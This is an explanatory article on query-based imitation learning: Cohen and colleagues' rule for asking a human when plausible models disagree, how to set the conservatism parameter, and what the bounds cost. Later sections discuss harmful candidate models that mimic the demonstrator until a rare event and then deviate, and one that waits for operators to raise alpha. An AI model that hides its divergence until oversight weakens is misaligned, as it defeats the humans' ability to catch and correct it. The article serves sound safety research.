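# Choosing query thresholds and query probabilities for imitators that ask a human when uncertain

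## How the imitator decides whether to ask

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *imitator*, learns to act by copying a *demonstrator*, usually a human who already does the job well. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, the designer records a batch of demonstrations, fits a model that predicts the demonstrator's action in each situation, and then lets the model act alone. A more cautious design keeps the demonstrator available. At every time step, the imitator either acts as it predicts the demonstrator would or makes a *query*, handing that decision to the demonstrator and learning from the answer. Queries take up the demonstrator's time, but without one the imitator may take an action the demonstrator would not have taken. The designer therefore has to decide how uncertain the imitator must be before it queries.

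### Acting without resets

It makes sense to keep the demonstrator on call because demonstrations cover only the situations the demonstrator gets into, and an early mistake can take the imitator outside those situations for the rest of the task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, gives the example of a misaligned grasp, after which the robot's observations may resemble nothing in the demonstrations. An imitator with low error on the demonstrations may therefore still fail in use.

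Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that an imitator with error rate ε per action in the demonstrator's situations is guaranteed only to keep its total error within T²ε over an episode of T steps (recounted in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). If ε is 0.001 and T is 20, that bound is 0.4, whereas adding the error rates of the 20 steps would give 0.02. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) contains a worse case, in which the error grows as 2^H over H steps. Errors tend to compound less when the imitator picks from a list of separate actions than when it sets continuous quantities such as joint angles. In the continuous case, no change to the learning procedure alone can rule out exponential growth, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior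 Cloning* (2025).

Formal work on imitation has usually made the problem easier by assuming that the environment restarts. Cohen and colleagues compare this to a driving program that receives a new car after every crash. The assumption fails for a program with only one car. It also fails for a program that emails potential clients in place of a sales representative, because nobody can restart a relationship with a client and no simulation could anticipate everything clients will want. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to a choice between two unfamiliar actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell which is which, and trying one may be irreversible, but it can avoid that risk by asking a mentor who knows the answer.

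Without resets, training and deployment are not clearly separate. The imitator keeps learning for as long as it runs, but how often it queries the human should change over time.

### Ignorance and chance

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance. They compare asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails with asking whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but they could look up *kichwa* in a dictionary, while nothing could tell them in advance how the coin will land.

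An imitator's epistemic uncertainty is about the demonstrator's policy, that is, the probabilities with which the demonstrator chooses among the actions in each situation. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when the imitator knows those probabilities exactly, because the demonstrator does not always do the same thing. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, mention demonstrators who solve a task in several valid ways. Suppose a human steers a robot round an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half. An imitator that knows this can choose a side at random itself. A query would take up the human's attention and teach the imitator nothing, because the answer would be just another random choice. A trigger that reacted to any spread in the predicted actions would keep querying at that obstacle forever.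 Keller and colleagues similarly point out that handing a robot's task to a stronger policy brings no expected gain where irreducible randomness affects both policies alike.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data come from, contrary to the usual view that more data removes it. In Young's construction, all the training examples come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips, while a hidden bit fixes the labels in another region. A million more examples from the training region would leave the hidden bit as uncertain as before, but a single label from the other region would reveal it. This favours querying over passively collecting more demonstrations, because the imitator queries in the very situations where its models disagree. But Young also shows that disagreement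 within an ensemble of trained networks, which is commonly used to estimate epistemic uncertainty, can shrink to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same.

### From disagreement to a query

Cohen and colleagues turned the idea into an exact rule. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post announcing the work, Cohen (2021) summarized the rule as "ask for help when plausible stochastic models disagree about probabilities." The imitator starts with a finite or countably infinite list of candidate models of the demonstrator. Each model is a complete policy that assigns a probability to every action, given the history h of everything that has happened so far. Each model also has a prior weight, and the weights sum to one. At every time step, the imitator does the following.

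1. It updates the weights. The posterior weight of a model π is proportional to its prior weight times the probabilities that π gave to the demonstrator's past answers: W(π | h) ∝ W(π) · ∏ π(a_k | h_k). The product runs over queried steps k only.
2. It ranks the models from heaviest to lightest, so that W₁ ≥ W₂ ≥ W₃ and so on.
3. It forms the *top set*. The model in place n enters if W_n ≥ α · (W₁ + … + W_n), where α, a number above 0 and at most 1, is the *conservatism parameter*.
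4. For each action a, it finds m(a), the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to a.
5. It makes one random draw. With probability m(a) it takes action a itself. With the leftover probability, θ = 1 − Σ m(a), it queries and the demonstrator picks the action.

The leftover θ is the *disagreement mass*.

The imitator's own actions do not change the models' weights, because they give no information about the demonstrator. An imitator that counted them would be treating its own guesses as evidence. A model is in the top set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of the models ranked at or above it. The heaviest model always passes this test, so the set is never empty. The set contains at most 1/α models, or twenty at α = 0.05, because the model ranked nth holds at most 1/n of the combined weight of the first n.

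The imitator uses the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives an action, rather than an average, so that it doesn't favour any action more than the demonstrator does when acting alone. This works if the top set contains the model that matches the demonstrator, because m(a) then cannot exceed the demonstrator's own probability of a. The imitator also queries with probability θ and lets the demonstrator choose, so the total probability of any action is at most 1 + θ times what it would be with the demonstrator in charge. This factor approaches one as θ shrinks. Cohen and colleagues use this inequality to prove their bounds on how far events can drift, so the bounds require the true model to stay in the top set, which depends on the choice of α.

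Disagreement mass rises when the top models differ about what the demonstrator will do, but not when they agree that the demonstrator acts at random. If every model in the top set gives left and right a probability of one half, the lowest probabilities sum to one and the imitator never queries. If one model is certain of left and another is certain of right, both lowest probabilities are zero and the imitator always queries. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies a related rule, in which the imitator stops the first time the competing models in a chosen set pick different actions. That works for deterministic demonstrators. It is too coarse for random ones, because two models may differ only slightly at each step, so Goel and colleagues instead add up the differences over the run. The rule with θ measures the size of the disagreement at each step, and small disagreements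 cause occasional queries.

### Three models, two actions

Suppose three models have posterior weights 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the available actions are a and b. The models assign action a probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, respectively, and assign the rest to action b. Each model's score is its weight divided by the combined weight of the models ranked at or above it. Model 1 scores 0.90/0.90 = 1, model 2 scores 0.09/0.99 ≈ 0.091, and model 3 scores 0.01/1.00 = 0.01. A model enters the top set if its score is at least α.

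| α | Models in the top set | Lowest probability of a | Lowest probability of b | Query probability θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1 and 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.005 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A model with one per cent of the weight raises the query probability from 0.3 to 0.8. Once a model passes the test, its weight no longer matters, and it can set the lowest probability by itself.

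If the imitator queries at α = 0.005 and the demonstrator chooses a, the weights become about 0.936, 0.062 and 0.001. Model 3 no longer passes the threshold, and the next time the models give these same probabilities, the imitator queries with probability 0.3. If the demonstrator had chosen b, the weights would have become about 0.667, 0.267 and 0.067, and model 3 would pass even at α = 0.05. At α = 0.2 the imitator does not query here, so its weights do not change. If model 3 is the true one, the imitator keeps choosing a with probability 0.9, where the demonstrator would choose it with probability 0.1, unless queries in other situations correct the weights.

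Cohen and colleagues tried the rule on a larger toy problem. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and specifies restaurants for three fussy clients, using four yes-or-no features per request. A candidate model consists of twelve probabilities, each 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 531,441 models. A client quits once the record of recommendations favours some other set of probabilities over the client's own by more than 100 to 1. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator queried on about 487 of 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client ever quit. Requests arrive on three steps in eight, so the imitator handled about 96 per cent of them alone. The imitator underestimates probabilities by using the lowest value among the models in its top set. At the thousandth step, for example, those models gave probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 for one combination of features, and the imitator used 0.11, although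 the leading model gave 0.22.

### When no candidate is right

In the travel agency example, one candidate matched the demonstrator exactly. This assumption is called *realizability*, and it means that the true model's prior weight, w, is above zero. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) traces the gap between imitator and demonstrator to imperfect search among the models, too few demonstrations, and *misspecification*, which means that the model class does not contain the demonstrator's policy. A better algorithm or more computation does not remove misspecification. Misspecification is also common. For example, a human driver may read a hand gesture at a junction that a car's perception system misses, a humanoid robot does not have the body of the person it copies, and even two robots of the same make wear differently.

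Some evidence suggests that misspecification matters more than a shortage of data in making errors compound. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports behaviour-cloning experiments in which errors grew strongly with the length of the run. Earlier experiments on similar tasks, with a model class that did contain the expert, had shown little growth. This evidence is only suggestive because it compares two separate sets of experiments. Misspecification is also a danger for the querying rule, because if every model in the top set makes the same mistake, θ is zero and the imitator does not ask. Cohen and colleagues concede that realizability is often infeasible, and leave approximate versions of it to later research.

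The rule is also hard to compute. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) call it intractable and treat a workable approximation as an open problem. An ensemble of trained models could stand in for the top set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers the relevant possibilities.

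### Two settings, one name

People use "the threshold" both for α and for the level of uncertainty at which the imitator queries. The conservatism parameter α determines which models' disagreement counts, and the *trigger* determines how much of it is needed for a query. Cohen and colleagues use θ itself as the query probability, while other designs query whenever an uncertainty score exceeds a *cut-off*, c.

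In the example with α = 0.05, the disagreement mass is 0.3, so the imitator is certain to query if the cut-off is 0.2 and does not query if it is 0.5. Lowering α to 0.005 raises the mass to 0.8, and the imitator then queries at both cut-offs. At a given step, lowering α can therefore have the same effect as lowering the cut-off. But a low cut-off cannot make up for a large α. At α = 0.2, the models that differ from the leading one are outside the top set, so the disagreement mass is exactly zero and the imitator does not query at any positive cut-off.

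### Counting queries and measuring divergence

*Query load* is the expected number of queries over a run. A run with query probability θ = 0.3 on ten steps and θ = 0.01 on ninety has a query load of 3.9. Plaut and colleagues require the load to grow more slowly than the length of the run, so that the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient. An agent that makes 100 queries in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million is consistent with this requirement, since its query rate falls from 1% to 0.1%.

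The number of queries can also equal the number of decisions. In the discussion under Cohen's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined N models, one of them correct, and N decisions. On one unknown decision, all the wrong models make the same catastrophic prediction. On each of the others, only one model gives a wrong answer. Any decision might be the dangerous one, so the imitator has to query on all N. Cohen accepted the conclusion but thought the case far-fetched, since in practice most wrong models would fail on the earliest observations.

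*Divergence* is the distance between what happens under the imitator and what would have happened under the demonstrator. The comparison makes sense only if the environment reacts to an action the same way no matter who chose it, a condition Cohen and colleagues call fairness. Three measures of divergence recur in the literature.

*Total variation* is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. If one policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the total variation for that choice is 0.3. The disagreement mass is also 0.3 when those two policies make up the top set. Small gaps can accumulate over a whole history, so a total variation of 0.01 at each of 100 steps can add up to about 0.63.

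*KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler) is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P, where P is the imitator's distribution and Q is the demonstrator's. With natural logarithms, the pair of policies just given, with 0.9 and 0.1 as the imitator's, has a KL divergence of about 0.23. KL divergence is far more sensitive than total variation to actions the demonstrator would never take. If the imitator takes such an action once in a thousand steps, total variation at each step is 0.001 and KL divergence is infinite. In the 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues prefer KL divergence because an outcome that is impossible under a trusted policy stays impossible under any policy at a finite KL divergence from it.

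The *probability of a bad event* is the most direct measure. The designer names an event, such as a client quitting within the first thousand steps, and compares its probability under the imitator with its probability under the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues argue that a rise from one in a billion to 1% should worry us much more than a rise from 1% to 2%, since people tend to keep devastating events rare. Calculated only over whether the event happens, total variation is about 0.01 for both rises, while KL divergence is about 0.15 for the first and 0.004 for the second.

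## Setting the conservatism parameter from the tolerated risk of failure

Cohen and colleagues prove guarantees that require the true model to stay in the top set. A smaller α makes this more likely but leads to more queries. The designer can derive α from the true model's prior weight, w, and the probability of failure they will tolerate, δ.

### The chance of losing the true model

The true model can lose posterior weight by chance. For example, a demonstrator who turns left two times in three will sometimes turn right five times in a row, which shifts weight from the true model to models that favour right. We can see how likely this is by tracking 1/W, where W is the true model's posterior weight.

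Suppose the true model has weight W = 0.1 and assigns probability 0.5 to each of two actions, a and b. The only other model has weight 0.9 and assigns probability 0.9 to a. If the demonstrator chooses a, W falls to about 0.058 and 1/W rises from 10 to 17.2. If the demonstrator chooses b, W rises to about 0.357 and 1/W falls to 2.8. The two choices are equally likely, so the expected value of 1/W after the update is 10, the same as before.

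This balance follows from Bayes' rule. When the demonstrator answers a query with action a, the update multiplies 1/W by M(a)/π(a), where π(a) is the true model's probability of a and M(a) is the average probability over all models, weighted by posterior weight. The demonstrator chooses a with probability π(a), so the expected factor is the sum of π(a)·M(a)/π(a) = M(a) over the actions the demonstrator might take, which is at most one. The weights do not change on steps without a query, so 1/W never rises in expectation, which makes it a *supermartingale*.

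*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares 1/W, where W is the true model's weight, to the price of a share that never makes money on average. The chance that such a price ever rises a hundredfold is at most one in a hundred. Otherwise an investor could buy the share, wait for the hundredfold price, sell, and make an expected profit. This is Ville's inequality (1939). Here 1/W starts at 1/w and reaches 1/α when the true model's weight falls to α. That is a rise by a factor of w/α, so the chance that it ever happens is at most α/w.

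A model with posterior weight above α is always in the top set, because the combined weight in the test for membership cannot exceed one. The chance that the true model ever leaves the top set is therefore also at most α/w. A designer who tolerates a failure probability δ can set

α = δw.

With w = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, α is 0.0001. The tolerated failure probability covers the imitator's whole lifetime rather than a single step, so the designer doesn't need to know how long it will run.

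Bengio and colleagues show that no better bound on the true model's weight holds in general. Their example has two models, and the true one has a small prior weight w. The true model gives the first observation probability δ, and the other gives it probability 1. This observation occurs with probability δ, and W then falls to about δw. The two models make the same predictions from then on, so W never recovers, but losing the true model would do no harm. Losing it does harm only if the models left in the top set later make a mistake together.

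The same paper tests several values of α in a simulated gambling task, where the models in the top set predict harm instead of a demonstrator's actions. A program chose among ten options for up to 25 rounds, and any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. A guardrail forbade an option if any model in the top set assigned too high a probability to an explosion. The guardrail rarely intervened when α was near one, and explosions were frequent. It forbade almost every option when α was near zero, so the program caused few explosions but earned little reward.

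The prior in this task was uniform over 1,024 models, so the theory guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001. At larger values, the guardrail still overestimated the risk far more often than the theory guaranteed, but the overestimates came from the less dangerous options. For options with a 50% chance of an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk. Good average performance is therefore not a reason to choose a large α.

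### What a small α costs

Cohen and colleagues' limited-querying theorem bounds the cubes of the query probabilities, added up over an endless run:

E[Σ θ³] ≤ S, where S = |A|·α⁻³·(24/w + 12).

Here |A| is the number of available actions, and S is the *query constant*.

The exponent of α comes from the proof's step from an average of models to individual models. Cohen and colleagues show that the average prediction of the n heaviest models has an expected sum of squared errors, over all the demonstrator's answers, of at most 6/w + 3. A model that contributes a share α of that average can have an error about 1/α times as large as the average's, so its squared error can be about 1/α² times as large. The top set can contain up to 1/α such models, which brings the total factor to 1/α³. These sums include only steps on which the demonstrator answers, which happens with probability θ, so the proof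 multiplies the squared disagreement, θ², by another θ and obtains a bound on θ³.

Halving α therefore multiplies S by eight if w stays the same. Under the rule α = δw, S is roughly 24·|A|/(δ³w⁴), so halving w multiplies S by sixteen.

The theorem implies that the query rate falls towards zero, but a finite sum of cubes still allows infinitely many queries. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first hundred million. Over T steps, the query load is at most T^(2/3)·S^(1/3). Querying at every step gives a load of T, so the bound is informative only once T exceeds S.

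With two actions and w = δ = 0.01, S is 2 × 10¹² × 2,412, or about 4.8 × 10¹⁵. An imitator that made one decision per second would have to run for about 150 million years before the theorem ruled out that it had queried at every single step, and a thousand times longer before the theorem guaranteed an average query rate below 10%.

| Prior weight w | Tolerated failure δ | α = δw | S with two actions |
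|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 9.6 × 10⁸ |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹¹ | 4.8 × 10³⁶ |
| 0.5 | 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.6 × 10²⁹ |

The bound is this weak partly because it covers demonstrators who act at random. If every candidate model is deterministic, counting the possible queries gives a much tighter bound. The imitator queries only when models in the top set predict different actions, and each answer eliminates at least one of them. The weights of models that have made no mistakes stay in proportion to their priors, so every model in the top set has a prior weight of at least αw. Since the prior weights sum to one, the imitator can make at most 1/(αw) queries, which is a million in the example with w and δ at 0.01. This argument fails for random demonstrators because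 a surprising answer does not eliminate a model that gave it some probability.

### Warm starts

The designer can raise w before the imitator starts acting. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the demonstrator make the first N decisions, then using the posterior as the new prior. If each answer eliminated half the wrong models, seven answers would raise the true model's weight from 0.01 to more than 0.5. With w = 0.5 and δ still at 0.01, α is 0.005 and S is about 9.6 × 10⁸, five million times smaller than before. At one decision per second, T would take about 30 years to exceed S, which is still too long for the bound to be of much practical use.

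A warm start helps more the sooner the wrong models make mistakes. If there are 100 equally likely models and each of the 99 wrong ones errs on a different step, it takes 98 answers to bring the true model's weight up to one half. A model that copies the demonstrator throughout the warm start and deviates only later keeps the same weight relative to the true model during the warm start.

The designer also cannot observe w. After a warm start, they may see that one model holds half the weight, but they cannot tell whether that model is the true one.

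### How far events can drift

While the true model stays in the top set, the imitator's own action probabilities at each step, summed over actions, fall short of the demonstrator's by θ. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the expected sum of θ³ over an endless run is at most S/(1 − δ). The imitator therefore converges to the demonstrator, although S can be so large that convergence takes longer than any real run.

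Small differences can still add up to a large change in events, so Cohen and colleagues also bound the KL divergence between whole histories. At each step it is at most θ, and adding up the steps gives

KL ≤ S^(1/3)·T^(2/3)/(1 − δ)² − log(1 − δ)

after T steps. Divided by T, this goes to zero. But the imitator can at most double the probability of any action, since the factor 1 + θ is never more than two. The divergence per step therefore cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, whatever S is. The theorem improves on this only after about 3S steps.

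The direction of the divergence is itself valuable. An ordinary Bayesian imitator acts on the weighted average of its models. Cohen and colleagues (2024) point out that this keeps small only the divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator. The average may still give some probability to an action the demonstrator would never take, which makes the divergence in the other direction infinite. An imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model in the top set never takes such actions while the true model is in that set.

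The last of the theorems is about bad events, and Cohen and colleagues call it *preserving unlikeliness*. Let p be the probability that a named event happens within T steps when the demonstrator is in charge. Let q be the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model stays in the top set throughout. At each step the imitator multiplies the probability of a history by at most 1 + θ. If every history contained a typical number of queries, q would be at most some fixed multiple of p. But the histories that lead to a rare event may be just the ones with far more queries than usual, and S limits only the average. The rarer the event, the more room there is for such histories. The result is

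q ≤ p · exp(T^(2/3)·(S/q)^(1/3)).

Because q appears on both sides, we have to solve for it. The solution goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly, and it is below one only if p is smaller than exp(−T^(2/3)·S^(1/3)).

This condition is too strict to meet at realistic values. For the warm start with S = 9.6 × 10⁸ and a run of 1,000 steps, the theorem gives an informative bound only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about 10^(−43,000). To bring the imitator's bound down to 1%, that probability would need about 4.6 times as many zeros. A simpler bound, q ≤ 2^T·p, holds because the imitator can at most double a probability at each step. It becomes informative at about 10^(−301), which is far better than the theorem but still useless in practice.

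But if p = 0, meaning that the demonstrator would never cause the event, then q is zero no matter how large S is. For example, this applies to a demonstrator who never sends a client's data to a stranger, provided that the probability of doing so is exactly zero under the true model.

Even then, the true model may drop out of the top set, so the total probability of a bad event is bounded only by q + δ. With δ at 1%, the guarantee allows that probability to rise from one in a billion under the demonstrator to 1% under the imitator, which is the increase that worries Cohen and colleagues. To rule this out, a designer needs a δ of about one in a billion, which raises S to 4.8 × 10³⁶, or to 9.6 × 10²⁹ after the warm start.

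### The bound and the travel agency

In the travel agency experiment, the bound on queries was far above the actual number. With a uniform prior over the 3¹² models, w is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, so α = 10⁻¹⁴ corresponds to a δ of about five in a billion. With 17 actions (the sixteen combinations of features, plus doing nothing), S is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The bound on queries over the 2¹⁵ steps is then about 6 × 10¹⁹, while the actual number was 486.75 ± 52.63.

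A rough calculation accounts for a number of this size. Suppose the demonstrator asks for a Michelin star one time in three for a certain client, and a wrong model predicts two times in three. Each answer about that client doubles or halves the true model's weight relative to the wrong one, for an average gain of a third of a doubling. An α of 10⁻¹⁴ is about 46.5 halvings, so the wrong model leaves the top set after about 140 answers. Three clients need about 420 answers, and somewhat more in practice, because the imitator has to wait for the slowest of each client's four features. By the thousandth step of one run, the weight of a wrong value for one of the first client's features had fallen to 2⁻⁴⁴, still high enough to stay in the top set.

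The number of queries in this problem therefore grows with the logarithm of 1/α. Halving α should add about nine queries, while S grows eightfold. The query constant does not predict the query load, and a designer who rejected a small α because of S alone might be giving up safety to save only a few queries.

But the experiment doesn't show that the worst case is better than S. Every answer about a client bears on all four of that client's features, so it tests a large share of the half-million models at once. None of the models matches the demonstrator for thousands of steps and then deviates. Cohen and colleagues give results for only one value of α. Twenty runs without a lost client are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 14% per run, so they cannot confirm a δ of five in a billion.

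### Whether a better bound is possible

Cohen and colleagues call the cubic dependence on α unfortunate and do not know whether it is necessary. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano asked whether the imitator's probability of catastrophe could stay within a factor of 1 + ε of the demonstrator's. Cohen thought it could but had not proved it, and was 75% confident that the weakness came from the proof technique rather than the algorithm.

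Without further assumptions, even a better proof could not bring the worst-case number of queries below 1/w. In Christiano's example with N equally likely models and N decisions, w is 1/N and the imitator has to query N times. For w = 0.01, this known lower limit is 100 queries, far below an S of 4.8 × 10¹⁵.

No later paper appears to have narrowed this gap. Bengio and colleagues restate the bound on losing the true model but do not count queries, and Cohen and colleagues' 2024 paper reuses the imitator and its bounds unchanged. Goel and colleagues obtain a much milder dependence in a different setting, with deterministic policies and sparse costs. The number of demonstrations their method needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies (the logarithm of 531,441 is only about 13) and does not depend on the length of the run.

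However, their imitator stops instead of querying, and it learns in advance from recordings of the situations the expert meets in the new environment. The guarantee limits the imitator's losses before it stops and, in the training environment, how often it stops. This is of little help when the imitator has to keep working, but it suggests that part of the difficulty in Cohen and colleagues' setting comes from never allowing the imitator to stop.

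### Estimating the true model's prior weight

The rule α = δw requires an accurate estimate of w. An estimate ten times too high makes the bound on the failure probability ten times larger than intended, while one ten times too low makes α ten times smaller than necessary and S a thousand times larger. Cohen and colleagues recommend an α a few orders of magnitude below w, but they offer no general way to estimate w, since it depends entirely on the prior.

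Koen Holtman, another participant in the 2021 discussion, gave an example of what happens when α is too large. Suppose there are 10¹⁰ equally likely models. One is true, and all the others copy the demonstrator until a certain moment, when they predict the same lethal action. With α at 10⁻⁴, the top set holds only 10⁴ of the tied models. The true model has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them, so the imitator will almost certainly take the lethal action without querying. With α at 10⁻¹¹, the top set contains all the models, and the imitator queries in time. This matches the formula, since α/w is a million in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

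A uniform prior at least makes w easy to calculate. The more general prior that Cohen and colleagues propose gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a true model 1,000 bits long would start with a weight of about 10^(−301). Christiano guessed that the weight of a correct model of a human is below 2^(−10¹⁴). If the number of queries is proportional to 1/w, let alone 1/w⁴, no imitator that starts from such a prior could become useful.

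Cohen replied in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that the true model's prior weight, w, is the wrong number to look at. As long as each answer eliminates a large share of the wrong models, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. The remaining wrong models would be ones that can predict the demonstrator correctly but would deviate given an opportunity. From then on, the number of queries depends on the ratio of these harmful models' combined weight, m, to the true model's weight. Cohen did not think that a number of queries proportional to m/w would be very bad.

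Christiano was not convinced that the ratio would be small. If models are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising for the true model to need 100 bits more than an effective harmful one. A prior based on program length would then give the harmful model 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times the weight of the true one. There would also be about 2¹⁰⁰ harmful models shorter than the true one, since one can always pad a short program with meaningless bits.

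Cohen's best guess was that the difference goes the other way. A harmful model has to compute what the demonstrator would do and also when to deviate. The part that computes the demonstrator's action is a complete model by itself and should be shorter than the whole. Christiano objected that a short program can generate a longer one and then run it, so the part can be longer than the whole. Cohen would have to show that whatever makes the harmful model short is also available to a harmless one, which Christiano regarded as the hard part of the problem.

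A theorem in the 2024 paper by Cohen and colleagues shows that for every model in a very general class, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before and then pursues a different goal. The second model is longer by roughly the length needed to describe the event and the goal, plus a small constant. Until the event occurs, no amount of data changes the ratio between the two models' weights, so a warm start cannot remove the harmful copies. Each copy is only somewhat longer than its original, but it is still longer, as Cohen had argued in 2021. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a ratio like 2¹⁰⁰. It does not exclude one either, since a harmful model might make the right predictions with a shorter description.

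Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who took part in the same discussion, proposed a rule for two actions and deterministic models. The designer knows that the harmful models have a combined prior weight of at most m and that the true model has a prior weight of at least w, and discards every model with a weight below w. At each step, the imitator adds up the prior weights of the surviving models that predict each action. It takes an action if that action's total exceeds the other's by more than m, or if no surviving model predicts the other action. Otherwise it queries the human. Under this rule, the ratio m/w directly determines the number of queries.

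A lead of more than m means that the harmless models would have chosen the same action by themselves. While the surviving weight is far above m, the imitator queries only when the two actions have almost equal support, so each answer removes about half of the weight, which can happen only about log(1/m) times. After that, every query removes at least one model with weight w or more, which can happen about m/w times. With m = 10⁻⁴ and w = 10⁻⁶, the total is a little over 100 queries. For the same w, two actions and δ = 0.01, S is about 4.8 × 10³¹.

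The saving depends on Kosoy's strong assumption that acting without a query is safe as long as no harmful model has influenced the choice. Under Kosoy's rule, wrong but harmless models can outvote the true one, and the imitator then acts without a query. Cohen and colleagues do not distinguish harmful models from harmless ones, and under their rule any model in the top set can force a query. Kosoy also assumes that a query can never make matters worse, and admits that m and w are not easy to determine.

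Christiano agreed that the rule determines the number of queries for deterministic humans. For humans who act at random, Christiano expected about (m/w)² queries, or 10,000 in the example above, because a harmful model could then shift the probabilities a little at a time. Cohen was more cautious about extending the rule to such humans, because probabilities that fall towards zero can still have an infinite sum, which cannot happen when each of them is either zero or one.

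If m/w is 2¹⁰⁰, Kosoy's rule fails as well. Kosoy at first argued that such a ratio would mean we almost certainly live in a simulation and have bigger problems than AI, but later withdrew the argument. Kosoy then suggested changing the prior so that harmful models lose their advantage in length. Christiano worried that a harmful model could exploit any imperfection in such a prior. They did not resolve the disagreement, and nobody has a way to measure m/w for a real class of models.

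### Raising α after a quiet period

An imitator with a small α may query often at first and then hardly at all. Its operators might conclude that it has learned enough and raise α to avoid the remaining queries, but then the guarantee would no longer hold.

Suppose a harmful model has a weight of 0.97 and the true model has 0.03. Both predict the same actions until step 10,000, when the harmful model predicts a disastrous one. With δ at 0.01, α is 0.0003 and the true model is in the top set. The true model gives the disastrous action a probability of zero, so the imitator queries at step 10,000, and the human's answer eliminates the harmful model. Now suppose the operators raise α to 0.05 at step 9,000 because the imitator has not queried for months. The true model's weight is now too low for the top set, so the disagreement mass at step 10,000 is zero and the imitator takes the disastrous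 action.

The months without queries were no evidence that the change was safe, because without new answers the true model had no more weight at step 9,000 than after the last query. In general, if the operators raise α to a new value α′, the bound on the chance of losing the true model becomes α′/W, where W is the true model's weight at that moment. From the original guarantee, they know only that W probably exceeds the old α, so α′/W could be far above one.

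Cohen described the same danger from the harmful model's perspective. If α is low enough, a model that deviates from the demonstrator only triggers a query and gets eliminated. A model capable of planning would therefore do best to keep copying the demonstrator, in case the operators "quietly increase alpha" after the billionth query. The imitator may need very few queries in the long run, but it must still be able to query at any step.

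To raise α, operators need new answers from the demonstrator, as in a warm start, and a lower bound they can defend on the true model's weight after those answers. The new α is that bound multiplied by a new tolerated failure probability, δ′. The total probability of failure is then at most δ + δ′.

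## Choosing between a hard cut-off and a random query

Once the designer has chosen α, the imitator can calculate the disagreement mass θ at every step. The designer must also choose a trigger, which turns θ into a query probability g(θ). With a hard cut-off at c, g(θ) is 1 when θ exceeds c and 0 otherwise. The original rule of Cohen and colleagues is g(θ) = θ. If that rule demands too many queries, the designer could use a *scaled rule*, g(θ) = λθ, with λ at most 1.

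Under the original rule, the imitator acts with probability 1 − θ, which is the sum of the lowest probabilities m(a). Under other triggers, the two numbers differ. For example, if θ is 0.009 and the cut-off is 0.01, the imitator is certain to act, but the lowest probabilities add up to 0.991. It therefore has to scale them up, so that whenever it acts, it takes action a with probability m(a)/(1 − θ). If θ is 1, every action has probability 0 under at least one model in the top set, and the imitator must query whatever the trigger.

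### One inequality for every trigger

The limited-querying theorem bounds the expected sum of θ³ by the query constant S. In θ³, the square measures disagreement and the remaining θ is the probability that the demonstrator answers. Under any other trigger that probability is g(θ), and the same argument gives

E[Σ g(θ)·θ²] ≤ S.

Cohen and colleagues prove only the case g(θ) = θ. The general inequality is derived from their proof but does not appear in their paper. The proof extends to other choices of g because it requires only two things of the trigger: all the candidate models must assign the same probability to a query, and they must also agree on the probability of each action the imitator takes alone, so that neither is evidence for one model over another. Any trigger that the imitator calculates from the history meets both conditions. The true model must still be among the candidates.

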